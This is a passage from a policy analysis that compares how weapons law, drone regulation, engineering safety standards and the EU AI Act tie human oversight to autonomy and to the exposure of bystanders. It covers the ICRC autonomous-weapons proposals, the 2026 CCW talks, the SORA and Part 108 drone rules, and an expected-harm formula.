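The history of landmines is also a test of how well limits based on exposure work. In 1980 states adopted a protocol restricting mines, and in 1996 they strengthened it with duties to fence and monitor minefields and to limit how long mines stayed active. Most states decided that this didn't protect people well enough, and in 1997 they agreed on a treaty banning anti-personnel mines altogether. Casualties have since fallen a great deal. The comparison shows how much restrictions on autonomous drones would depend on armies following them in the middle of a war. It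 doesn't show that the restrictions would fail, because a drone with a time limit and a supervisor is much easier to control than a buried mine.

The proposed limits apply only to autonomous weapons. The ICRC defines these much as the Pentagon does, but includes mines. The limits on such a weapon become stricter as more people are exposed to it. Four hypothetical cases illustrate this.

| Weapon and setting | Treatment under the ICRC proposals |
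|---|---|
| Bomb that a pilot drops on a chosen building in a city | No extra limits, only the general law of war |
| Ship's gun that fires by itself at missiles on the open sea | Allowed, with supervision and limits on time and area |
| The same gun in a busy port | Not allowed while civilians are present |
| Drone that hunts soldiers in an empty desert | Banned |

The bomb could kill more bystanders than the other three weapons combined, yet none of the extra limits would apply to it. Software that proposes targets for people to approve is also outside the ICRC's definition. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article on the American position, describes how Israel's Lavender system generated tens of thousands of potential human targets in Gaza, with operators often spending about twenty seconds on each. Because a person approved each strike, a treaty like the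 one the ICRC proposes would have left Lavender subject only to the general law of war.

The rule about civilian presence can also be too strict. Read literally, it would stop a city from using an automatic gun to shoot down missiles aimed at its own residents, even though falling fragments might be far less dangerous to them than the missiles. A rule based on overall risk to civilians would allow the gun if it saved more people than it endangered. The ICRC's rule is cruder, but commanders would find it easier to apply and harder to manipulate, because they would only need to establish whether civilians were there.

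### The ban on targeting people

The ICRC would ban the drone in the desert even though it endangers no bystanders. Soldiers are normally lawful targets, so the ban must rest on something other than risk to civilians.

The ICRC's legal argument is mainly about soldiers who are *hors de combat*, or out of action, because they have surrendered, are in enemy hands or are too badly wounded or sick to defend themselves. The law protects anyone in this position, and a soldier can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds. No single gesture of surrender has universal legal force. France and Belgium treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to negotiate. A soldier putting down a rifle can look much like one about to pick it up, particularly to a machine that detects only shapes and movements. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine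 realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law. An army that sent out large numbers of weapons that couldn't recognise surrender might also violate the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors.

Danger to civilians is still part of the case. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) includes among its other reasons for the ban the risk that police forces would adopt these weapons and that criminals or terrorists would acquire them. In those hands, a machine that targets people is more dangerous to the public than one that targets only warships. But this danger depends on the weapons spreading, and it can't explain why a professional army shouldn't use one in an empty desert.

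A broader third-party test, which counts harm to targets as well as bystanders, would explain more of the ban, because the weapon could wrongly kill a soldier who is trying to surrender. But it wouldn't explain why the ban covers only autonomous weapons, since bombs and artillery shells can't recognise surrender either, and armies are allowed to use them against soldiers. The ICRC also objects on ethical grounds to machines selecting people to kill, and these objections are similar to the argument from human dignity.

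Some treaties protect soldiers from particular weapons but allow equivalent weapons against equipment. States outlawed anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines, and blinding lasers but not lasers that destroy equipment. Harm to bystanders was a major reason for the ban on mines. The ban on blinding lasers follows from a different rule, which forbids weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, even to enemy soldiers.

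### Do critics misread distinction?

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, published in the *Texas National Security Review* in December 2025, disputes the legal case against autonomous weapons. It mainly argues that distinction regulates attacks rather than weapons. A bomb can't tell a soldier from a cleaner, but using one is lawful if the commander aims it at a military target and takes proper care. On this view, an autonomous weapon that sometimes makes mistakes should have to meet the same standard.

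The article makes a similar argument about surrender and injury. The protocol protects a soldier who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", so attackers don't have to guess at unexpressed intentions, and machines can learn to recognise raised hands and discarded weapons. It also protects those whom an attacker *should* recognise as out of action, a standard that depends on the information reasonably available. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear a wounded man screaming, but the pilot of a fast jet can't, and the law doesn't hold the pilot to the infantryman's standard. The legal duties of an autonomous weapon's user would likewise depend on the weapon's sensors and its distance from the fighting.

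The article's central example is an enemy headquarters in a city. Five to ten civilians usually work inside, and a few dozen more work in the office building next door. By assumption, the headquarters is important enough that up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate. The attacker has a guided bomb and an autonomous drone with a gun. The bomb would kill everyone in the headquarters and might harm people next door. The drone would shoot every soldier but also mistake some mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols, so the attacker expects it to kill three to five civilians.

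The article argues that the attacker's target is the headquarters in both cases, though a critic might object that the bomb kills civilians as a side effect, whereas the drone picks them out and shoots them. According to the article, the drone makes no choices in the legal sense and only carries out a process that the attacker set in motion. Because the drone would kill fewer civilians, the duty to take precautions requires the attacker to use it instead of the bomb. In this example, a test based only on harm to bystanders favours the more autonomous weapon.

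The reasoning in the ICRC's paper, which first came out two months before the article, leads to a different conclusion. The two differ on what counts as an attack. For the ICRC, each occasion on which an autonomous weapon selects and engages a person or object is an attack, and the user must make sure beforehand that each one will be lawful. On this view, shooting a cleaner holding a mop is an attack on a civilian and can't be treated as a side effect of attacking the headquarters, however valuable the headquarters is. The article treats the whole raid as one attack on a building. The protocol defines attacks only as "acts of violence against the adversary", which doesn't settle the question, and the ICRC acknowledges that experts disagree about where an attack begins and ends.

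The example also leaves the attacker only two options. The ICRC argues that precautions may require an attacker to use a different weapon if that weapon would let a person step in before a strike. If the attacker could fly a similar drone by remote control, a pilot might recognise the mop. If the drone goes from room to room, it is closer to the infantryman in the trench than to the jet, so by the article's reasoning its user would have to meet a high standard in recognising surrender.

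The article argues convincingly that the mere possibility of error doesn't make every use of an autonomous weapon illegal, because that standard would outlaw most other weapons too. This weakens the claim that existing law bans all autonomous weapons, but it doesn't refute the ICRC's case for a treaty. States have often banned weapons that the general rules didn't clearly prohibit, and they could decide that a simple ban on using autonomous weapons to target people would protect more lives than leaving each commander to judge.

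### The talks at the United Nations

Diplomats have discussed such rules mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties, which already has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of government experts began formal talks on autonomous weapons in 2017. From 2024 it worked on a draft called the rolling text, which the chair kept revising as states commented. The group's mandate was to agree on elements of an "instrument" without deciding whether it would be binding.

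The best-known phrase in the draft was "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Because the draft was about autonomous weapons, this control would have to come from measures such as testing, limits on the mission and the ability to switch the weapon off, rather than from a person approving every target. At the experts' meeting in March 2026, more than 70 states supported a binding standard along these lines or one of "meaningful human control", covering a weapon from design to use.

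The United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. According to the Lieber Institute article, American diplomats argue that existing law already requires human judgment where it matters, that fixed standards would handicap armies whose enemies ignore them, and that commanders remain accountable in any case. They also share the Pentagon's view that the right level of judgment depends on the weapon and its surroundings, which lets each state decide how much the surroundings matter.

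Russia objects more to binding rules than to the phrase. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September, records Russia's delegate calling human control an important way of ensuring that these weapons comply with the law. But the delegate wanted each state to choose its own methods, and saw no convincing reason for new bans or restrictions. In a short, noncommittal statement, China supported developing rules for new technologies within the convention and wanted states to agree by consensus on what to do next. Austria wanted negotiations on a protocol, and warned that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would resolve nothing.

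By then the draft had lost some of its strictest provisions. In December 2025, the expert group's *Rolling Text* (2025) still told states not to manufacture or acquire autonomous weapons that couldn't comply with the law of war. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the experts' final session, the chair explains that a paragraph was removed because some delegations thought its use of "shall" sounded too much like a treaty. Austria identified it as the paragraph covering manufacture. In August, the ICRC complained that the draft didn't ban targeting people and no longer limited the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. It warned that without such additions, the text might only restate existing law. For instance, one of the December provisions prohibited using autonomous weapons to attack civilians,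 which is already illegal with any weapon.

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September and sent it to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva in November. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the convention makes decisions by consensus, so any party can block one.

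Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the bargaining in detail from the viewpoint of someone who wants a treaty. A majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, alternatives to "negotiate" and "protocol" had appeared in the text, and Løvold blames the United States and Russia for steadily weakening it. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both had gone, and the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would be binding. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, also reports that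 diplomats failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules.

The ICRC's limits therefore remain proposals, and autonomous weapons are subject to the same general law as other weapons. States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. They wouldn't need Russian or American consent, but the treaty would bind only the states that joined it.

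## Exposed people as the test: drone rules and safety standards

The law of war leaves each commander to judge who might be hurt in an attack. Civil aviation authorities make more of these judgments in advance. They classify drone flights by the people underneath, using the drone's weight, its distance from people and population maps, and require more proof of safety as the danger to those people grows. Drone law is the clearest case of oversight that depends on bystanders, although autonomy still matters.

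### Uninvolved persons in European law

EU Regulation 2019/947, which has applied to civil drones since the end of 2020, defines bystanders, or "uninvolved persons", as people who aren't taking part in the flight or don't know the operator's instructions and safety precautions. Guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, adds consent to the definition. People count as involved only if they broadly understand the risk and can refuse to take part without missing the event they came for. A concertgoer who has read a notice about a filming drone is still uninvolved if they can avoid the drone only by leaving the concert.

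The regulation has three categories of flight. The open category needs no prior authorisation, but the drone must weigh less than 25 kg, stay within 120 metres of the ground and normally remain in the pilot's sight. It may never fly over an assembly, which the regulation defines as a crowd too dense for people to move away. How close it may come to bystanders depends mainly on its weight. Drones under 250 grams may pass over them, many drones of up to 4 kg must keep 30 metres away, and the heaviest must stay at least 150 metres from residential, commercial, industrial and recreational areas.

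A flight that breaks any of these limits usually falls into the specific category, where the operator assesses the risk and in most cases needs the national authority's permission. The certified category, which is closest to ordinary aviation, covers drones that carry passengers, drones at least three metres across that fly over assemblies of people, and drones carrying cargo that could seriously endanger third parties in an accident.

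The regulation also has a rule about autonomous operations, which it defines as those in which the remote pilot can't intervene. A drone that follows a programmed route while a pilot stands ready to take over is automatic, not autonomous. EASA permits automatic flights in every category but excludes autonomous ones from the open category, so a 200-gram drone crossing an empty field needs authorisation if nobody can intervene. In effect, either danger to bystanders or the lack of a pilot able to step in can take a flight out of the open category. In the specific category, an operator may fly without a designated pilot if it assigns the pilot's responsibilities in some other way.

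### One drone in three places

Operators in the specific category usually assess risk with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), written by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. EASA adopted version 2.5 in 2025. The operator first looks up the flight's ground risk class in a table, using the drone's size, its top speed and the highest population density below it. A second table combines this class with the risk of hitting other aircraft to give a level from I to VI, which sets how strictly the operator must prove that its equipment, procedures and crew are safe.

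Take a drone with a two-metre wingspan and a top speed of 30 metres per second, flying low in uncontrolled airspace.

| Place | People per square km | Ground risk class | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed site | No uninvolved persons | 1 | II |
| Village | 300 | 5 | IV |
| City | 10,000 | 7 | VI |

The drone and its autopilot are the same in all three rows. Except for the closed site and the most crowded places, each row of SORA's table covers ten times the population density of the row before and raises the class by one. Flights whose class is still above 7 after safety measures fall outside SORA and into the certified category.

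The operator can lower the class by showing that fewer people would be hurt. Over the city, it might show that buildings would shelter most people from a drone this light, which lowers the class by at least one. It might also fit a tested parachute, which lowers the class by one more. The flight would then be in class 5 and need the same level of assurance as the flight over the village without these measures.

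SORA's treatment of the pilot has also changed. In version 2.0, a drone that stayed in the pilot's sight started in a lower class than one that didn't, except over a closed site. The table in version 2.5 drops this distinction. Operators can instead subtract a class for having their crew watch the ground, but only if the crew can steer the drone away from people and so reduce the number at risk.

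### Flying over people in the United States

The American rules for small drones put more weight on how badly a crash would injure one person. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows flights over people in four categories, and its *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Over People* (2021) bases the first three on the risk of injury to people on the ground. Category 1 drones weigh no more than 0.55 pounds (250 grams) and have no exposed rotating parts that could cut skin. A Category 2 drone must not injure anyone more severely than a rigid object delivering 11 foot-pounds of energy, about what a 1.5 kg brick has after falling one metre. The limit for Category 3 is 25 foot-pounds, but these drones may not fly over open-air assemblies. Category 4 is for drones with an airworthiness certificate.

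FAA (2021) does not count people as exposed if they take part directly in the operation, are under a covered structure, or are inside a stationary vehicle. The exclusion of sheltered people is a cruder version of SORA's allowance for shelter. Population density plays no part, so a Category 2 drone is subject to the same injury limit over a lone walker as over a busy pavement.

These rules assume that the pilot or an observer can see the drone. Flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) require individual waivers, of which 657 were active in mid-2025, according to *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, an analysis by the drone industry association AUVSI. In August 2025, the FAA proposed replacing most of these waivers with a general rule, Part 108, which is not yet final. The White House office that vets regulations has had the final version since 10 July 2026, and the legal deadline for publication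 is 7 December (Ryan 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Its contents were not public when the FAA submitted it (Harrison 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*), so only the terms of the 2025 proposal are known.

Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* describes the proposal's five categories of population density. The FAA would determine an area's category from LandScan USA, a map that divides the country into small cells and estimates how many people are in each.

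| Category | Distance from people | Main added condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over a mile from any group of 10 | Stay 50 feet from non-participants |
| 2 | Within a mile of 10 people | Restrictions on the type of radio link |
| 3 | Within a mile of 25 people | Check flight plans for conflicts with other drones |
| 4 | Within half a mile of 100 people | Hold an operating certificate |
| 5 | Within half a mile of 2,500 people | Detect and avoid aircraft that don't broadcast their position |

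Operators with an operating certificate come under closer FAA supervision and must have a formal safety management system and a training programme. A simpler permit is often enough below Category 4. Drones would still not be allowed to fly over large open-air gatherings.

### How many drones per supervisor?

Under the proposed Part 108, autonomy would reduce some human requirements. Flight coordinators would oversee the drones and intervene if necessary, but the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* says they wouldn't need a pilot's certificate. The FAA, quoted in DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025), reasons that the pilot's role shrinks as drones become more autonomous and the industry relies on technology for safety. Responsibility would move to the operating company and the manufacturer. Woolpert's *Part 108* (2025), a surveying company's guide, describes this as a move from a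 human in the loop to a human on the loop. Some operators wanted more human control than the proposal allowed. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm's account of the public comments, lists a "prohibition on manual pilot control" among their complaints.

No published summary of the proposal gives a formula linking population density to the number of drones one person may supervise. Pilot Institute says the manufacturer's operating instructions would set the ratio of aircraft to flight coordinators, and the FAA would consider each plan to fly several drones individually. Permits would limit the number of active aircraft for the whole operator. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025) lists limits of 100 for package delivery in Category 3 or below, 25 for aerial surveying in the same areas, and 10 for agriculture in Category 1. The largest fleets could therefore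 fly over more people than the smallest, partly because delivery drones are limited to 55 pounds, while farm drones may weigh up to 1,320. A company with 100 drones could assign five or fifty coordinators to them if the manufacturer's instructions and the FAA allowed it.

AUVSI notes potential confusion about the proposed limit on how many drones one person may supervise. Zoldi's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* describes an industry meeting where panellists read the draft as letting one supervisor run a fleet in some settings but only one drone in others, even when the drones fly themselves. They wanted the limit to depend on demonstrated safety. It would make sense for the limit to depend on population density too. If a coordinator fails to notice that one of 20 drones is losing power, the crash could kill someone in a suburb but would probably destroy only the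 drone in a wheat field.

NBAA (2025), the National Business Aviation Association's response, argues that the density categories measure how bad a crash could be but not how likely it is. A single building in the countryside could put a flight in Category 4, and the categories ignore the protection that roofs give. NBAA wants to abolish them because the rest of Part 108 is supposed to make the drones safe anyway. But reliable drones still sometimes crash, and where they crash matters. The objection better supports combining density with reliability and shelter, as SORA does.

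CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* makes a different criticism, that population density is a good guide to the danger on the ground but a poor one to the danger of hitting another aircraft. A crop-duster pilot flying low over nearly empty land is also a bystander. Outside Category 5 and the busier controlled airspace, the proposal wouldn't require drones to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position, and in many of these places the crewed aircraft would have to give way to the drone. Counting only people on the ground would make such a flight look low-risk because it leaves out the pilot, who is in the most danger.

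### Standards that combine harm and human control

Engineers often combine the two tests into one rating instead of choosing between them. MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, does this for software. The Department of Defense requires the weapons covered by its autonomy directive to comply with this standard.

For hardware, the standard combines the severity of an accident with its probability. The probability that new software will fail is hard to estimate, so for software the standard replaces probability with the degree of control the software has. The result is an index from 1, for software that needs the most rigorous checks, to 5, for software with no effect on safety.

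| Software's control over the hazard | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: nothing can reliably intervene in time | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: a safety mechanism has time to intervene, or an operator must act at once on what the software displays | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant: another person or system must complete the command, with independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
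| Influential: the software informs decisions, but avoiding an accident doesn't depend on the operator's response | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code and do in-depth safety testing, whereas at index 4 they need only do safety-specific testing. Autonomous software that could cause only a minor injury is rated 4, while software that only influences a decision is rated 3 if the accident could be catastrophic. When an accident could be catastrophic, software that relies on an operator to react immediately gets the same rating as software that nobody can stop.

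However, the matrix doesn't single out danger to third parties. One death makes an accident catastrophic, whether the victim is a passer-by or a crew member, and a hundred deaths don't raise the rating. A loss of $10 million also counts as catastrophic, so software that could crash an expensive drone into an empty sea may need the most rigorous checks.

The car industry's standard for electronic faults, ISO 26262, rates the risk of a fault by three factors. Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, injuries people may well not survive. Exposure, from E0 to E4, measures how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, such as driving at speed on a wet road. Controllability, from C0 to C3, measures how easily the driver or anyone else at risk could avoid the harm. At least 99% of people could avoid it at C1, at least 90% at C2, and fewer than 90% at C3.

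The three factors determine a safety level from A to D, with D requiring the most stringent engineering. A steering fault that could kill (S3), in a situation that makes up more than a tenth of driving time (E4), needs level B if nearly every driver could correct the car (C1) and level C if about 95% could (C2). It needs level D in a driverless car where nobody else could avoid the crash (C3). Autonomy raises the requirement to the extent that it removes someone who could have prevented the crash. "Exposure" here refers to how common the driving situation is, so it doesn't count the people who might be hit.

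### Calculating expected harm

The sum of individual risks, introduced earlier for any machine that can harm several people, can be broken down to show where human control comes in. Suppose a system makes *e* dangerous errors a year and nobody catches a share *m* of them in time. It then has *e × m* accidents a year. If each accident reaches *n* people on average, and each of those people suffers average harm *s*, the expected harm per year is:

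H = e × m × n × s

Expected harm is the rate of dangerous errors (*e*), times the chance that no person catches an error (*m*), times the number of people exposed (*n*), times the severity for each person (*s*). An autonomy test mainly measures *m*, which equals 1 when nobody can intervene. A test of danger to third parties mainly measures *n* and *s*. Neither test necessarily measures *e*, which NBAA finds missing from the density categories.

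Suppose two fleets use the same model of drone, and each has ten dangerous errors a year. A crashing drone hits everyone in an area of 100 square metres and kills half of them, and nobody is under a roof. The first fleet flies without human supervision over villages with 300 people per square kilometre, where an average crash hits 0.03 people. The second flies over a city with 10,000 people per square kilometre, where an average crash hits one person. Its human supervisors catch 80% of its errors. A third fleet also flies over the city, without supervisors but with better software.

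| Fleet | Errors a year (*e*) | Share uncaught (*m*) | People hit per crash (*n*) | Chance of death (*s*) | Deaths a year (*H*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villages, unsupervised | 10 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| City, supervised | 10 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| City, unsupervised, better software | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The supervised fleet is less autonomous than the village fleet but kills nearly seven times as many people. To match the village fleet's safety, its supervisors would have to catch 97% of the errors, but people who monitor mostly reliable machines tend to miss rare faults. The third fleet shows that cutting errors by four-fifths saves as many lives as a supervisor who catches four-fifths of them. If its software improved further, to one error a year, this fully autonomous fleet would be safer over the city than the supervised one.

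Supervision is still useful in the example, because the second fleet would kill five people a year without it. The same supervisors would save only 0.12 lives a year over the villages, so if there are too few for both places, they should work in the city.

### What the formula leaves out

Multiplying averages gives the wrong answer when the factors rise together. Suppose half of a fleet's errors happen on quiet days, when supervisors miss 10% of them and each crash reaches one person. The other half happen on busy days, when supervisors miss 50% and each crash reaches nine people. Multiplying the averages, 30% and five people, gives 1.5 people reached per error. The true figure is 2.3, because supervisors miss more errors on the days when each crash reaches more people.

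Shared failures are another problem. One coordinator may be able to rescue any single drone out of 50, but if a network fault disables all 50 at once, most will come down before the coordinator gets to them. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, describe the same danger for automated cars. A faulty update, a power cut that turns off traffic lights or an overloaded phone network could affect hundreds of vehicles at once, whereas human drivers rarely all make the same mistake at the same time. Average risk measured on ordinary days can miss these shared failures.

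An operator may not know how many people are exposed. The panellists in Zoldi's report complained that coarse population data could put a small city or a university campus in Category 5, the same category as the centre of a metropolis. Underestimating exposure is more dangerous. A village with 300 residents per square kilometre might have 3,000 people per square kilometre on the day of its summer fair, and if the operator relies on a residential map, its estimate of harm will be ten times too low.

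A new machine's error rate is also hard to know. American roads have about one death per 74 million miles, and when Koopman and Widen wrote, robotaxi companies were each claiming one to three million miles. Waymo, the largest of them, has since passed 100 million miles without a human driver. At the average American rate, we would expect between one and two deaths over that distance, still far too few for a precise comparison. Minor crashes are common enough to compare sooner, but they predict deaths only if the two rates rise and fall together.

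### Shifting risk onto pedestrians

The formula adds up harm regardless of who suffers it. Koopman and Widen argue that automated cars could reduce total deaths and still be unacceptable if they shifted risk onto pedestrians or other vulnerable people. They quote an example from the transport researcher Noah Goodall, in which automated cars kill 1,000 fewer car occupants a year but 100 more pedestrians, so total deaths fall by 900. In their own, more extreme example, total deaths fall by half, but everyone still killed is a child getting on or off a school bus.

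A 2020 European Commission report on the ethics of automated vehicles takes a similar view, as Koopman and Widen point out. It recommends that no category of road user face more harm than before, even if total harm falls, and suggests that cars adapt their behaviour to reduce existing inequalities in risk. Hansson's three roles help explain this rule's appeal. Unlike passengers, pedestrians share the danger without having chosen the ride or benefiting from it.

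That reasoning is weaker than it looks in Goodall's example, because some of the 1,000 occupants would have been in other people's cars and so didn't choose the automated car either. If 400 of them were in other cars, third-party deaths would fall by 300 even with the extra pedestrian deaths. A test of total harm to third parties would then favour the automated cars, while the Commission's rule would reject them. The Commission's rule also depends on how finely one divides road users. With enough groups, such as cyclists over 70 or wheelchair users at night, deaths in at least one will probably rise by chance.

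Advocates of early deployment argue that more people will die if deployment is delayed. Koopman and Widen cite a 2017 study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves that popularised the idea of putting automated cars on the road once they are even 10% safer than human drivers. If the only choice were between Goodall's two outcomes, refusing the cars would mean accepting 900 more deaths a year. Much of Koopman and Widen's argument is about what the public will accept, and public anger alone doesn't show that refusing the cars would be right.

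But manufacturers usually have other choices. If their cars hit more pedestrians because they detect people poorly at dusk, they can slow the cars down at dusk or keep them off certain streets while engineers fix the fault. This could keep most of the benefit to occupants without the added risk to pedestrians. People who look only at the total can also miss improvements that a company hasn't made. Koopman and Widen describe cars whose automatic emergency brakes save many lives but whose computer driver cancels out part of that gain. The cars still look safer than the average vehicle, even though they would be safer with the computer driver turned off.

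Regulators can detect both problems only if they record deaths and injuries separately for occupants, people in other cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and compare each automated car with a similar one driven by a person.

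## Effects on people's rights as the test: the EU AI Act and data protection law

Safety rules for drones and cars mainly deal with physical injury. Software that scores people can cause them to lose a job, a loan or a visa, and European Union law treats these losses as harms that can justify human oversight. Two EU laws cover these harms under different conditions. Under the AI Act, adopted in 2024, the duty of oversight depends mainly on a system's purpose. One article of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts important decisions about people only if a machine makes them alone.

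### Bans, high-risk uses and everything else

The AI Act bans some uses of AI, including social scoring and most software that infers employees' emotions at work. Few of these bans depend on what humans do. One that does is the ban on predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits. That ban doesn't cover software that supports a human assessment already based on facts about a crime.

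High-risk systems are legal, but the companies that make and use them must meet the Act's main duties, including human oversight. A system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex I of the Act lists EU laws on products such as medical devices, lifts and toys. AI that is a safety component of one of these products, or is itself the product, is high-risk if those laws require a third party to assess the product. Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

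For some systems, the Act requires only transparency. For example, chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must label it. The Act sets no specific duties for most other software, such as spam filters. It has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, and these rules depend on the model rather than its use. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

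Annex III classifies AI systems by their risk to third parties, but much less precisely than the drone rules do. Lawmakers decided in advance which uses could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights, and the number of people affected doesn't change a system's class. Software that ranks ten applicants for a bakery job is high-risk, just like software that ranks a million applicants for a multinational.

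The Act excludes AI supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Software that proposes targets for an army is therefore outside the Act, however many civilians it endangers. If a police force later uses the same software to search for suspects, the Act applies to that use.

### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Annex III rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards were late and many countries hadn't set up their supervisory authorities. The amended timetable is:

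| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new bans, and the marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk products in Annex I |

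The new bans cover AI that makes child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, also dates the bans to 2 December.

As of December 2026, the AI Act does not yet require anyone to oversee a hiring tool. A vendor that sells the first copy of a tool before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the high-risk duties, unless it significantly changes the design.

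### Where autonomy comes in

The Act defines an AI system partly as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". This requirement is low enough that a tool that calculates a score for a benefits clerk can meet it, even though the clerk makes every decision.

Autonomy matters more once a system is high-risk. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires oversight measures to match "the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must build in some of the measures or specify them for the organisation that uses it. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it. None of this requires a person to approve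 each decision, and for some systems a supervisor with a stop button could be enough.

The high-risk rules therefore come close to the priority version of the third-party thesis. Possible harm to others determines whether oversight is required, and autonomy helps determine how much. Autonomy can also affect which uses are listed in Annex III, because when the Commission considers adding one, it must weigh, among other factors, how autonomously the system acts and whether a person can override it.

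Article 14 has one stricter rule, for systems that identify people at a distance, such as cameras that compare passers-by with a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each checker wrongly confirms one false match in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one false match in a hundred. The second check helps less if the same lookalike fools both checkers.

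But EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. In these areas, a false match can lead to arrest or deportation. A waiver might save time when police are looking for a kidnapped child, but it removes a protection from the people a mistake would hurt most.

### Systems that only assist

A company can't avoid the high-risk rules just by adding a human. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement doesn't change what a system is for, so it can't change the system's class. The Act requires human oversight of systems already classed as high-risk. The Commission published the draft in May 2026, three months after the legal deadline for the guidelines, and consulted on it until 23 July, according to its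 *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

The Act does release some Annex III systems that have little influence on decisions. Under Article 6(3), on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system can be exempt if it is meant to do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by year group;
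- improve work that a person has already finished, such as by flagging contradictions in a written decision;
- detect patterns in past decisions, such as inconsistencies in a teacher's marking, without replacing or influencing the earlier assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment, such as by finding the laws that apply to a benefits claim.

These conditions mostly concern how much a system influences a decision, though they resemble a test of autonomy. In one of the draft's examples, software arranges job interviews by comparing calendars and proposing times. It could do this without anyone's approval and still be exempt, because it doesn't affect who gets the job. Software that ranks the candidates is high-risk even if it never rejects anyone. The European Commission reads the exemptions narrowly, so a system that scores or recommends an outcome in a particular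 case doesn't count as merely preparing for the decision.

Under the EU AI Act, software that writes a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications is exempt, but software that chooses the qualifications itself is high-risk because it helps determine who has a chance of being hired. The Texas bill drew the line less carefully and might have required an assessment for software that helped with wording a job advertisement.

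An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, however small its part in the final decision, so none of the four exemptions applies to it. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their health, reliability or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, and neither is assessing the risk of a shipping container from its route and contents. A tool that checks past hiring decisions for inconsistencies could qualify for an exemption, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

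The provider first judges whether its system is exempt, much as the American armed services first judge whether a weapon is exempt from senior review. A provider that claims an exemption must document its reasons before selling the system and enter the system in an EU database. The Omnibus simplified the entry but still requires it. Regulators can therefore see which companies have claimed an exemption and ask for their reasons, whereas the Pentagon publishes no comparable list of exempt weapons.

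### The GDPR's rule on automated decisions

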